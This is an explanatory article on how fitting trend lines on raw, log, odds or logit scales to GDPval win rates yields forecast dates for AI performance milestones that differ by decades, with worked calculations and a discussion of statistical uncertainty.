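# How the choice of y-axis scale changes forecast dates for AI task performance

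## What is a win rate, and what does it mean to extrapolate it on a chosen scale?

Forecasters often estimate when AI will reach some level of performance by plotting AI models' test scores against the models' release dates, fitting a straight line to the points and extending it. When the score is a percentage, the same data can give different dates depending on whether the vertical axis shows the percentage, its logarithm, the odds or the logarithm of the odds. For scores close to 100%, these dates can differ by decades.

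GDPval, a test OpenAI published in September 2025, is a convenient example because its scores are percentages capped at 100%, its first results cover only a handful of models, and at least one forecaster has already extrapolated them on all four scales.

### How GDPval produces a win rate

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark meant to measure how well AI models do paid knowledge work. It covers 44 occupations, from lawyers and registered nurses to film editors and order clerks, in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, these are the occupations with the largest total wages among those whose tasks are mostly digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task usually comes with reference files and asks for a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck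 or a legal brief. An expert needs about seven hours per task on average. OpenAI made 220 of the tasks public, and the published scores come from those.

The graders are also professionals from the relevant occupation. Each grader sees the request, the reference files and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human expert, and ranks the two. The blinding was imperfect because Grok, xAI's model, sometimes referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt every task three times and gave each attempt to three graders, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

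The win rate is the share of these comparisons in which graders prefer the AI's work to the human's. Patwardhan and colleagues say one advantage of GDPval is that it has no "upper limit", because they could replace the human opponent with ever stronger models. But the win rate against human experts cannot exceed 100%, and that is the rate used in forecasts about AI matching or beating professionals.

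Graders can also call a draw. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists three possible verdicts on the AI's work: "better", "as good as" or "worse than" the human's. A "wins or ties" rate counts the first two together, and people often call that a win rate too. The research group Epoch AI distinguishes the two rates on its GDPval page, but other accounts have not. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* described the top score, 47.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as how often the AI did better than an expert, but that figure includes ties.

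The GDPval paper is unclear about whether its win rate counts ties. Its table of speed and cost savings defines the win rate as how often graders rate the model's work better than the human's, and lists 39.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Three months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had 38.8% wins or ties and 35.5% clear wins, and listed 37.1% under the heading "no ties". The table most likely counts ties despite its definition, because 39.0% is only 0.2 percentage points above the wins-or-ties figure but 3.5 points above the clear-wins figure.

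GPT-5's wins-or-ties rate is only 3.3 points above its clear-win rate. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI released in December 2025, the difference is 21.1 points, with 70.9% wins or ties and 49.8% clear wins. Its rate under "no ties" is 61.0%. A forecast that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025 was therefore right for wins or ties but, judging by this model alone, narrowly wrong for clear wins. If 21% of comparisons end in a tie, a model that wins as often as it loses has a wins-or-ties rate of about 60.5%, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that the model and humans are level.

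### Four scales for one score

Let p be the score as a fraction, so 75% is 0.75, and let t be time. A straight line means something different on each of the four scales.

- The raw scale is p itself. A straight line, p = a + bt, adds the same number of percentage points every year.
- The log scale is ln p, the natural logarithm of the score. A straight line multiplies the score by the same factor every year, which is exponential growth: p = e^(a + bt).
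- The odds are p/(1 − p), or wins per loss. A score of 75% is odds of 3. A straight line adds the same number of wins per loss every year, so that p = (a + bt)/(1 + a + bt).
- The logit, or log-odds, is ln(p/(1 − p)). It runs from minus infinity to plus infinity and is 0 at 50%. A straight line multiplies the odds by the same factor every year, and in terms of p it is the S-shaped logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bt)).

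When the score is a wins-or-ties rate, the odds are the number of wins and ties per loss. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the forecast date, because changing it multiplies the line and the target by the same factor.

| Score | Raw (points) | Log (ln p) | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | −2.079 | 0.143 | −1.946 |
| 50% | 50 | −0.693 | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 75 | −0.288 | 3 | 1.099 |
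| 90% | 90 | −0.105 | 9 | 2.197 |
| 95% | 95 | −0.051 | 19 | 2.944 |
| 99% | 99 | −0.010 | 99 | 4.595 |
| Distance from 50% to 75% | 25 | 0.405 | 2 | 1.10 |
| Distance from 95% to 99% | 4 | 0.041 | 80 | 1.65 |

Most of the problem is in the bottom two rows. Moving from 95% to 99% takes 4 percentage points, 80 units of odds or 1.65 logits. That is about a sixth of the distance from 50% to 75% on the raw scale and a tenth on the log scale, but one and a half times the distance on the logit scale and 40 times on the odds scale. A straight-line extrapolation will therefore take very different amounts of time to get from 95% to 99%, depending on the scale.

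### From a set of scores to a date

The usual procedure comes from work on a different measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model completes half the time. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that length against release date, and found that the length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A post on the forum LessWrong, *GDPval models could automate the U.S. economy by 2027*, applied the same approach to GDPval's first scores. Its main chart uses the logit, and an appendix repeats the extrapolation with the raw percentage, the logarithm and the odds.

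The forecaster begins by choosing which models to include. Many releases are smaller or cheaper than what came before, and the question is usually what the best available model can do. So the forecaster keeps only the frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every model released before them. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, give a formal version: a model is on the frontier if no model with an earlier date has a higher score. Among GDPval's first results this picks out three models:

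- OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, with 12.4%
- OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, with 34.1%
- Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, with 47.6%

GPT-5, with 38.8%, drops out because it appeared two days after Opus 4.1.

Even this step leaves some room for choice. OpenAI released a smaller model, o4-mini, on the same day as o3, and although it scored lower, the formal rule lets both in. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well above GPT-4o, and Epoch AI lists a version of it from March 2025, a few weeks before o3. With that date Gemini would be a frontier model too. Conventions for dating differ as well: Kwa and colleagues use the day on which a lab first announced a model, whereas Pimpale and colleagues use the day of its official release to the public. When a trend rests on three points, one point more or less matters, and the LessWrong post calls its own extrapolation "highly uncertain". (It also reports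 dates from a regression on all the models, not only the frontier.)

Next, the forecaster converts each score to the chosen scale. The three frontier scores become 0.14, 0.52 and 0.91 in odds, or −1.96, −0.66 and −0.10 in logits.

The third step is to fit the line g(p) = a + bt, where g(p) is the converted score. Ordinary least squares chooses the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared vertical misses. Those misses are in the units of the chosen scale, so the scale also affects how much each model counts in the fit. An error of one percentage point is about 0.09 logits near GPT-4o's score and about 0.04 near Opus 4.1's, so after squaring it counts roughly five times as much for GPT-4o. Pimpale and colleagues instead fit the logistic curve to the scores themselves. This gives the same kind of curve, but if the fit minimises errors in percentage points, its slope can differ a little from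 that of a line through the logits.

Finally, the forecaster chooses a milestone m, such as 50%, 75% or 95%, converts it to the same scale and finds the date when the line reaches it, t = (g(m) − a)/b. On the logit scale, the LessWrong post forecasts mid-2026 for 75% and late 2027 for 95%. A milestone of 100% works only on the raw and log scales, because its odds and logit are infinite and a straight line never reaches infinity.

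### Redrawing a chart is different from refitting a curve

"Changing the axis" can refer to two separate operations, and only one of them changes the forecast.

Suppose a forecaster fits a straight line to the percentages, then redraws the chart with a logit axis. The line now looks bent because equal steps in percentage points are unequal steps in logits. But every point keeps its date and percentage, so the line still crosses 75% on the same day. If the forecaster instead converts the scores to logits before fitting the line, the result is a logistic curve in percentages, which generally crosses 75% on a different day. Redrawing that curve on an ordinary percentage axis doesn't change its crossing date either.

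Plotting software makes it easy to confuse fitting a trend to transformed data with redrawing an existing trend on a transformed axis. In ggplot2, a widely used charting package, a user can apply a logarithm either to the scale or to the coordinate system. According to the reference page for *coord_transform*, which does the latter, ggplot2 transforms scales before it computes any statistics, including a fitted line, and transforms coordinates afterwards. The two commands can therefore draw the same points on the same axes with different trend lines.

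Choosing a scale therefore means choosing a growth curve. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares such curves directly, fitting a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve (similar to the logistic but asymmetric) to the best score to date on each of several AI benchmarks. In other cases the choice is easy to miss. Patwardhan and colleagues write that performance on GDPval is improving "roughly linearly", and OpenAI describes a "clear linear trend" from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in its announcement. Both phrases refer to the percentages themselves. They are reasonable summaries of scores between 12% and 39%, but a straight line extended far enough would predict a win rate above 100%, which is impossible.

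## How far apart are the dates that the four scales give for the same data?

GDPval's first results led to three different accounts of how fast AI is improving at professional work. OpenAI called the trend linear, the LessWrong post fitted a straight line on the logit scale, and the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser cited the results alongside exponential trends. If extended, a straight line reaches a 95% win rate in March 2026 on the log scale, May 2027 on the raw scale, August 2027 on the logit scale and 2057 on the odds scale.

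### Linear, logistic or exponential?

The word "linear" applies most directly to OpenAI's models. Patwardhan and colleagues refer to frontier models in general in their abstract, but the chart behind the claim shows only OpenAI models. They kept the wording when they published the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

In its announcement, OpenAI refers to a linear trend in the text, but a chart caption for the same data reads "more than tripled in a year". The score did triple, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5, although it took almost 15 months. Another linear gain of 26.5 percentage points would bring the score to 65.5%, while another tripling would bring it to 117%.

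Even for the period the data cover, "roughly linear" is a loose description. The score rose by about 25 percentage points a year from GPT-4o to o3, then by about 12 points a year from o3 to GPT-5. If the last model is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 instead of GPT-5, the rate after o3 is about 41 points a year. Progress therefore seems to slow down or speed up depending on which of these two models, released two days apart, is used as the endpoint.

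The LessWrong post used Opus 4.1 because it fitted the line to frontier models from any company. By that line, a model released when the post appeared would already have beaten an industry expert on an average task. The post described its forecasts as dates by which experts would prefer the AI's work 75% or 95% of the time, but this overstates the result because the scores include ties. The post also proposed running several models released between GPT-4o and o3 through GDPval to fill the 11-month gap between the first two points.

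The trade publication PPC Land covered Schrittwieser's reading in *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*. According to the article, Schrittwieser discussed GDPval together with results from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. Those results range from about one second for GPT-2 to more than two hours for Grok 4, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. PPC Land described software engineering as "just one domain showing exponential advancement" and turned to GDPval for evidence from other sectors.

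Task length has no maximum, so it can keep doubling. For a percentage, "exponential" could mean a straight line on the log scale, which soon passes 100%, or a straight line on the logit scale, which never reaches 100%.

### The scores and release dates

The dates below are new calculations from published scores and release dates, not figures from the LessWrong post. Every step is shown so that readers can check it.

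| Model | Release date | Years since GPT-4o | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 0 | 12.5% | −1.946 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 0.925 | 35.2% | −0.610 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 1.229 | 47.6% | −0.096 |

The release dates come from the companies' announcements: OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) and, for o3, OpenAI (2025). The scores come from Patwardhan and colleagues. Their scores for GPT-4o and o3 are slightly higher than the 12.4% and 34.1% in the list of frontier models above. Using the lower scores would delay the raw, log and logit dates by less than two weeks, and the odds date for 95% by about four months.

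All the milestones below are for wins or ties. A forecast for clear wins would have to use lower scores for all three models. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.1*, a page of benchmark results for that model, lists a GDPval score of 44%, which is most likely the model's rate of clear wins.

### The logit line by hand

Let t be the number of years since 13 May 2024. The mean of the three times is 0.718 and the mean of the three logits is −0.884. To find the slope by ordinary least squares, subtract the means, multiply each model's time difference by its logit difference, add up the products and divide by the sum of the squared time differences:

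b = [(−0.718)(−1.062) + (0.207)(0.274) + (0.511)(0.788)] / [0.718² + 0.207² + 0.511²] ≈ 1.222 / 0.820 ≈ 1.490

The line passes through the point of means, which gives the intercept:

a = −0.884 − 1.490 × 0.718 ≈ −1.955

The fitted line is therefore logit(p) = −1.955 + 1.490t. A rise of 1.490 logits a year multiplies the odds by e^1.490, or about 4.4, each year, so they double about every five and a half months. Converted back to percentages, the line gives 12.4% for GPT-4o, 36.0% for o3 and 46.9% for Opus 4.1, all within one percentage point of the actual scores.

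A score of 75% has a logit of 1.099. The line reaches it at

t = (1.099 + 1.955) / 1.490 ≈ 2.05 years,

which is 31 May 2026. The same step with a logit of 0 gives 4 September 2025 for 50%. With 2.944, it gives 26 August 2027 for 95%, and with 4.595, it gives 4 October 2028 for 99%. The dates for 75% and 95% are close to the LessWrong post's "mid-2026" and "late-2027", though the second is a little early. Exact days are useful for checking the arithmetic, but three data points can't support that much precision.

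### The dates on all four scales

The other three lines need the same calculation, with the percentage, its logarithm or the odds in place of the logit.

| Scale | Fitted line | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | p = 0.119 + 0.276t | 27.6 percentage points |
| Log | ln p = −2.075 + 1.095t | score multiplies by 3.0 |
| Odds | p/(1 − p) = 0.116 + 0.578t | 0.58 more wins per loss |
| Logit | ln(p/(1 − p)) = −1.955 + 1.490t | odds multiply by 4.4 |

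Solving each equation for the milestones gives these dates:

| Scale | 50% | 75% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Sep 2025 | Aug 2026 | May 2027 | Jul 2027 | Jul 2027 |
| Log | Aug 2025 | Dec 2025 | Mar 2026 | Apr 2026 | Apr 2026 |
| Odds | Nov 2025 | May 2029 | Jan 2057 | about 2195 | never |
| Logit | Sep 2025 | May 2026 | Aug 2027 | Oct 2028 | never |
| Earliest to latest | 3 months | 3 years 4 months | 31 years | about 169 years | – |

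The four scales give nearly the same date for reaching 50%, but this is a weak test of how much they differ, because Opus 4.1 was already only 2.4 points short. The gap was so small that the first version of the GDPval paper said models had matched or beaten experts in "just over half" of tasks, even though it reported 47.6% for the best model. Patwardhan and colleagues later corrected this to "just under half".

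At 75%, the odds scale gives a date almost three years after the next latest, while the other three dates fall within eight months of each other. At 95%, those three dates span 17 months, and the odds date is 29 years after the latest of them. Someone who saw only the log version of the forecast would have expected AI to win or tie 95% of comparisons by spring 2026, while someone who saw only the odds version would conclude that this won't happen within most current professionals' careers.

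The order of the dates also depends on the milestone. The raw line reaches 75% about three months after the logit line, but it reaches 95% first, by more than three months. The two lines cross in March 2027, at a score of about 91%. So the logit scale can be called more optimistic or more cautious than the raw scale only for a particular milestone.

The forecast time between reaching 95% and 99% success varies even more. It is two weeks on the log scale, under eight weeks on the raw scale, 13 months on the logit scale and 138 years on the odds scale. This matters for any job where a failure rate of one in 20 is unacceptable but one in 100 would do.

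Two of the lines eventually predict impossible scores. The log line passes 100% in April 2026 and reaches 200% in November 2026. The raw line passes 100% in July 2027. Its dates for 95% and 99% come only weeks before that, so they depend on progress continuing without slowing until the score is almost 100%.

Comparing the predicted scores on a single day makes the disagreement look smaller, except for the log line. For 31 December 2026, the odds line gives 62%, the raw line 85%, the logit line 88% and the log line 225%. The raw and logit forecasts are only three points apart, so the choice between those two scales matters much less for forecasting next year's score than for forecasting the date of 99%.

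### Swapping one model

The choice of models also changes the dates. OpenAI claimed a linear trend for its own models, so a line that follows the claim closely should end with GPT-5 instead of Opus 4.1. The next table shows the dates recalculated from GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5, using GPT-5's score of 39.0% and release date of 7 August 2025.

| Scale | 75%, frontier models | 75%, OpenAI models | 95%, frontier models | 95%, OpenAI models |
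|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Aug 2026 | Mar 2027 | May 2027 | Jan 2028 |
| Log | Dec 2025 | Mar 2026 | Mar 2026 | Jun 2026 |
| Odds | May 2029 | May 2031 | Jan 2057 | Jun 2070 |
| Logit | May 2026 | Sep 2026 | Aug 2027 | Mar 2028 |

On the raw scale, OpenAI's models gain about 22 percentage points a year, compared with 28 for the frontier models. Swapping the last model delays the forecast date for 95% by about eight months on the raw scale and six or seven on the logit scale. Both delays are longer than the three to four months between the raw and logit dates for the frontier models, so for a 95% milestone, the choice of models matters at least as much as the choice between these two scales.

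That isn't true of the other two scales. Moving from the logit scale to the odds scale delays the 95% date by decades with either set of models, and moving to the log scale brings it forward by well over a year. The order of the scales also stays the same with OpenAI's models alone, where the raw scale still gives a later date than the logit scale for 75% and an earlier one for 95%.

### A 95% win rate is not 95% of the economy

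The LessWrong post concluded from its forecast that AI could automate most of current US GDP as early as 2027. It added that new kinds of valuable work might appear that AI does badly. A 95% win rate on GDPval also wouldn't show that AI could do 95% of today's work, because the benchmark covers only part of today's work.

The 44 occupations in GDPval earn about $3 trillion a year in total, roughly a tenth of US GDP, but GDPval omits much of the work in those occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency. Up to 40% of the work in a "digital" occupation can therefore be physical, and GDPval leaves that part out. It also leaves out tasks that require communication between people, proprietary software, personal data or a lot of unwritten know-how. OpenAI cautions that most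 jobs are more than "a collection of tasks that can be written down".

The tasks are also easier to start than much real work, because each request supplies context that a professional would often have to find. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the reference files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

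Checking the AI's work takes time too. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time an expert would save by asking a model for one attempt, reviewing it and redoing the task if the attempt wasn't good enough. An expert needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review the AI's version. At GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the expert works only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With a win rate of 95% and the other numbers unchanged, the same formula gives about three times as fast. Even at 100% it would be about 3.6 times, since the expert would still review everything.

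The formula leaves out the harm that serious mistakes can cause. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. A win rate counts such a failure the same as a usable report that was slightly less detailed than the human's.

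## Why do the dates diverge, and can the data choose the scale?

All four lines pass near the same three scores and then separate, because each follows a different rule for how the speed of progress depends on the current score. Three scores are too few to show which rule is right. The log line fits the scores best, but replacing one model with another released two days later reverses the ranking of all four scales.

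### Four growth laws

A straight line on any scale means that the converted score g(p) rises by the same amount, k, every year. By the chain rule, g(p) rises at a speed of g′(p) × dp/dt, where g′(p) is the steepness of the scale at p and dp/dt is the speed at which the score itself rises. Setting this equal to k gives dp/dt = k/g′(p), so the score moves slowly wherever the scale is steep. Each scale then has its own growth law:

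- Raw: g′(p) = 1, so dp/dt = k. The speed never changes.
- Log: g′(p) = 1/p, so dp/dt = kp. The speed is proportional to the score, and progress keeps accelerating.
- Logit: g′(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), so dp/dt = kp(1 − p). The speed depends on both the score and the room left above it. It peaks at 50%.
- Odds: g′(p) = 1/(1 − p)², so dp/dt = k(1 − p)². The speed depends only on the room left, squared, so progress slows from the very beginning.

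With the slopes fitted to the three frontier models, the laws give these speeds in percentage points a year:

| Score | Raw | Log | Logit | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 27.6 | 13.7 | 16.3 | 44.3 |
| 50% | 27.6 | 54.7 | 37.3 | 14.5 |
| 75% | 27.6 | 82.1 | 27.9 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 27.6 | 104.0 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| 99% | 27.6 | 108.4 | 1.5 | 0.006 |

The behaviour near 100% is easier to see in the failure rate, 1 − p, which here is the share of comparisons the AI loses. The failure rate falls by 27.6 points a year on the raw scale until it reaches zero, while on the log scale it falls faster and faster until it reaches zero.

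When p is almost 1, the logit-scale law is close to dp/dt = k(1 − p), so the failure rate shrinks by a constant factor each year, here about 4.4. Von Hippel (2015), in *Linear vs. Logistic Probability Models*, similarly notes that doubling the odds roughly halves 1 − p when p is close to 1. The fitted odds double about every five and a half months, so the failure rate falls from 5% to about 2.5% in that time, and to about 1.25% after another five and a half months.

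On the odds scale, the failure rate falls only as one over time. Its reciprocal, 1/(1 − p), equals the odds plus one and grows by a fixed 0.578 a year, so each halving of the failure rate takes twice as long as the one before. Going from 5% to 2.5% takes 35 years, and going from 2.5% to 1.25% takes another 69.

Moving from 95% to 99% success cuts the failure rate to a fifth. At the fitted slopes, this takes about 1.1 years on the logit scale ((4.595 − 2.944) / 1.490) and about 138 years on the odds scale ((99 − 19) / 0.578).

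### Why the lines agree close to the data

The four dates for 50% almost coincide because any line fitted to the three scores has to pass near them, and even a sharply curved line is nearly straight over a short distance.

The raw and logit lines stay close for longer. The steepness of the logit scale, 1/(p(1 − p)), is 4 at 50% and 6.25 at 20% and 80%, so the logit is nearly linear in the percentage between 20% and 80%. A straight line drawn from 20% to 80% stays within 1.7 percentage points of the logistic curve through the same two points. Outside that range the steepness rises quickly, to 21 at 95% and 101 at 99%.

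Applied statisticians have a rule of thumb based on this. Von Hippel recommends an ordinary linear model for probabilities between about 20% and 80%, because it fits about as well as a logistic model and is easier to interpret. Allison (2017), in *In Defense of Logit*, argues for the logistic model but accepts the approximation. *Hierarchical logistic regression in Stan* (2015) mentions another shortcut, which is to divide a logit slope by 4 to get the change in probability near 50%. For GDPval, 1.490 / 4 is about 0.37, or 37 percentage points a year.

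How well a straight line approximates the logit depends on how much the logit's steepness changes across the scores in question, so the range from 20% to 80% isn't special in itself. Von Hippel (2017), in *When Can You Fit a Linear Probability Model?*, describes using a linear model for childhood obesity, which rose from 9% to 13% of children, because the logit is nearly straight over such a narrow range. GDPval's frontier scores start at 12.5%, where the steepness is 9.1, so a straight line fits them a little less well than it fits scores between 20% and 80%.

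The rule justifies fitting a line to scores within the range, but not extending the line beyond it. Suppose a score takes two years to climb from 20% to 80%. A straight line through those two points reaches 95% six months later, while a logistic curve through them takes more than 13 months. Going from 80% to 99% takes under eight months on the straight line and about 28 months on the logistic curve. Two forecasters who agree about every score so far could therefore disagree by well over a year about when the score will reach 99%.

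### What R² can and can't show

R² is the usual measure of how well a line fits. It is one minus the ratio of the sum of the squared misses to the sum of the points' squared distances from their mean, so 1 means a perfect fit. The table shows R² for the frontier models, which end with Opus 4.1, and for OpenAI's models, which end with GPT-5. The last two columns give the typical miss (the root mean square) in percentage points, after each line is converted back to percentages.

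| Scale | R², frontier models | R², OpenAI models | Typical miss, frontier | Typical miss, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.987 | 0.988 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Log | 0.9995 | 0.974 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Logit | 0.9989 | 0.979 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Odds | 0.935 | 0.996 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

For the frontier models, the log line has the highest R², but it is also the first to predict an impossible score, above 100%. The log and logit laws differ only by the factor 1 − p, which keeps the logit line under 100%. This factor makes little difference to the fit because all the data lie below 50%, where progress speeds up under both laws.

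R² values for different scales aren't comparable, because each measures the errors and the total variation in its own units. The odds line for the frontier models has an R² of 0.935 in odds, but the same curve has an R² of 0.956 when it is compared with the same three scores in percentages. Scott and Wild (1991), in *Transformations and R^2*, give a real example of two models that are identical for all practical purposes but have very different R² values on their transformed scales.

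A better model can have a lower R². In a simulation in the University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?*, taking logarithms corrects the uneven size of the random errors, yet R² falls from 0.061 to 0.054. In another, a straight line fitted to clearly curved data has an R² of 0.85.

One remedy is to undo the transformation before measuring the errors, as the last two columns of the table do, along with most of the definitions discussed in *Transformations, regression geometry and R2*. But this still favours the raw line, because it was fitted to minimise errors in percentage points and the other three curves were not.

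This problem came up in a dispute over METR's results on the length of tasks that AI can complete. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to those lengths and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. However, they fitted their curve to the lengths, whereas METR fitted a line to the logarithms of the lengths, and the few longest tasks account for most of the error in length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and say it is "impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone".

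### Three points leave one miss

A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its intercept, so it can always pass exactly through two points. Three points leave one degree of freedom, so the only evidence about the shape of the trend is whether o3, the middle model, lies above or below the line joining the other two.

On the raw scale, a straight line from GPT-4o to Opus 4.1 puts o3 at 38.9%, 3.7 points above its actual score. The scores therefore bend upward, which suits the log and logit scales. If the line ends at GPT-5 instead, it puts o3 at 32.4%, 2.8 points too low, and the odds scale goes from the worst fit to the best.

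With one degree of freedom, a very high R² is also weak evidence of any trend. According to the University of Sussex's *Table of critical values for Pearson's r*, the correlation between three pairs of numbers must reach 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level, which means an R² of about 0.994. The raw line's R² is only 0.987. That would be impressive with 30 models, but with three, an R² at least that high would arise by chance between 5% and 10% of the time. The scores clearly did rise, because the gain of 35 points is far larger than the error in measuring them.

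### How precisely GDPval measures each score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set, so a different sample would have given a slightly different score. If a model has probability p of answering each of n independent questions correctly, the variance of its score is p(1 − p)/n. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error.

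Choosing n for GDPval takes some care because each model's 1,980 comparisons cover only 220 tasks, and the nine grades for each task aren't independent evidence. Miller gives the example of a maths test that sets 250 problems in ten languages each, where allowing for the repetition made the standard error 1.9 times as large.

The agreement between GDPval's graders gives a rough estimate of n. Patwardhan and colleagues found that two experts judging the same piece of work agreed about 71% of the time. At a win rate of 40%, two graders choosing independently would agree 52% of the time, so 71% implies a correlation of about 0.4. If all nine grades for a task were correlated that strongly, they would be worth about two independent grades, and n would be roughly 470 across the 220 tasks. Grades for different attempts at a task are probably less correlated, which would raise n, but the tasks come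 in groups of five per occupation, and any similarity within a group would lower it. The calculations below use the cautious figure of n = 220.

Even the standard formula is doubtful with so few tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the formula gives unreliable error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, even when researchers adjust for grouped questions.

Changing the scale also changes the size of the sampling error. A small error in p is multiplied by about g′(p) when p is converted to g(p). For logits, g′(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), so the sampling variance p(1 − p)/n becomes about 1/(np(1 − p)). GPT-4o has the most precise score of the three in percentage points, with a standard error of 2.2 points against 3.4 for Opus 4.1, but the least precise in logits, with 0.20 against 0.14.

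Ordinary least squares ignores these differences. Massey University's *Transformations* explains that the choice of scale determines which quantity is assumed to have constant variance. The raw line assumes that the three scores are equally precise in percentage points, and the logit line assumes that they are equally precise in logits. On both scales, the largest standard error is actually about 1.5 times the smallest, but the most precise score on one scale is the least precise on the other, so sampling error gives no reason to prefer either. The assumption is less accurate on the other two scales, where the ratio is about 2.5 (log) and 4.2 (odds).

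The usual correction is to weight each point by the inverse of its variance. Rodríguez's *Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* gives these weights as np(1 − p) on the logit scale, so GPT-4o counts less than half as much as Opus 4.1. Weighting brings the 95% date forward by only five days, because the three points already lie close to a line.

### Testing the four lines against sampling error

Dividing each squared miss by its sampling variance puts the misses on all four scales in the same units. If a scale is right and sampling error is the only source of misses, the sum of these scaled squared misses should follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

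With n = 220 and each line fitted to minimize this sum, no scale fails the test. The largest values are 2.1 for the frontier models, on the odds scale, and 2.3 for OpenAI's models, on the log scale. With n = 470, the odds scale fails for the frontier models (4.6) and the log scale fails for OpenAI's models (5.0). If all 1,980 comparisons were independent, only the log and logit scales would pass for the frontier models and only the odds scale for OpenAI's, so no scale would pass for both.

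Even a failure on this test wouldn't show that the growth law is wrong, because models differ for reasons other than sampling error and release date. For example, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 were released two days apart, but their scores differ by 8.6 points, so no smooth trend over time can fit both.

The log line's narrow lead over the logit line is even weaker evidence for choosing between them. Their typical misses for the frontier models differ by about a tenth of a percentage point. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing AI test scores, warns that a 2-point gap is often within the noise even on a benchmark with a few thousand questions.

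### How far sampling error moves the 95% date

The next table shows the forecast date for 95% after changing one score at a time by one standard error (n = 220) and refitting the logit line. The original date is August 2027.

| Model | Score | Standard error (points) | 95% date if the score is lower | 95% date if the score is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 2.2 | May 2027 | December 2027 |
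| o3 | 35.2% | 3.2 | October 2027 | July 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 3.4 | November 2027 | June 2027 |

GPT-4o's score has the largest effect on the forecast, although its standard error in percentage points is the smallest. It is the only score at the start of the line, where the logit scale is steep and magnifies any error. A higher score for GPT-4o delays the forecast because it makes later progress look slower.

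If the three errors are independent, they give the 95% date a standard error of about four months, or a little under three months with n = 470. The real standard error may be smaller because every model attempted the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks would raise all three scores, which would change the slope less than an error in one score alone.

Four months is slightly more than the gap between the raw and logit dates for 95%, but it is small compared with the 17 months between log and logit, and negligible compared with the 29 years between logit and odds. Better measurement wouldn't close even the smallest of these gaps, because an error in a score moves the lines in the same direction. If Opus 4.1's score were one standard error lower, the logit date would move from August to November 2027 and the raw date from May to August, leaving them about three months apart.

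Later scores can distinguish between some of the scales. For early February 2026, six months after Opus 4.1, the fitted lines predict 53% on the odds scale, 60% on the raw scale, 65% on the logit scale and 83% on the log scale. A single new frontier score could therefore be strong evidence for or against the log line. The raw and logit lines are much harder to tell apart. Until they cross in March 2027, their predictions stay within about 6.5 points of each other, which is less than the difference between the scores of Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.

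## Which scale is justified for a bounded win rate?

Three scores can't settle which scale is right, so a forecaster needs other reasons to choose one. A scale for a win rate should pass three tests:

- Its forecasts stay between 0% and 100%.
- The forecast date is the same whether the forecaster counts the AI's wins or the human's.
- A plausible account of how AI and humans compete makes the line straight.

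Of the four scales, only the logit passes all three tests, and it passes the third only if the AI's strength grows by a constant factor each year.

### Staying between 0% and 100%

The raw and log lines don't work for a win rate, because the raw line passes 100% in July 2027 and the log line passes it in April 2026. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a post on the blog Splained, criticises one such curve, an exponential that Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, fitted to GDPval scores. Mollick's curve doubles every 237 days and would pass 100% around 21 April 2026. By summer, according to the post, AI "should be beating human experts 110% of the time".

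Capping the curve at 100% removes the impossible scores. Mollick's chart for another benchmark, GPQA Diamond, uses an exponential that goes flat at 100%, but this implies that progress will keep accelerating until AI reaches a perfect score.

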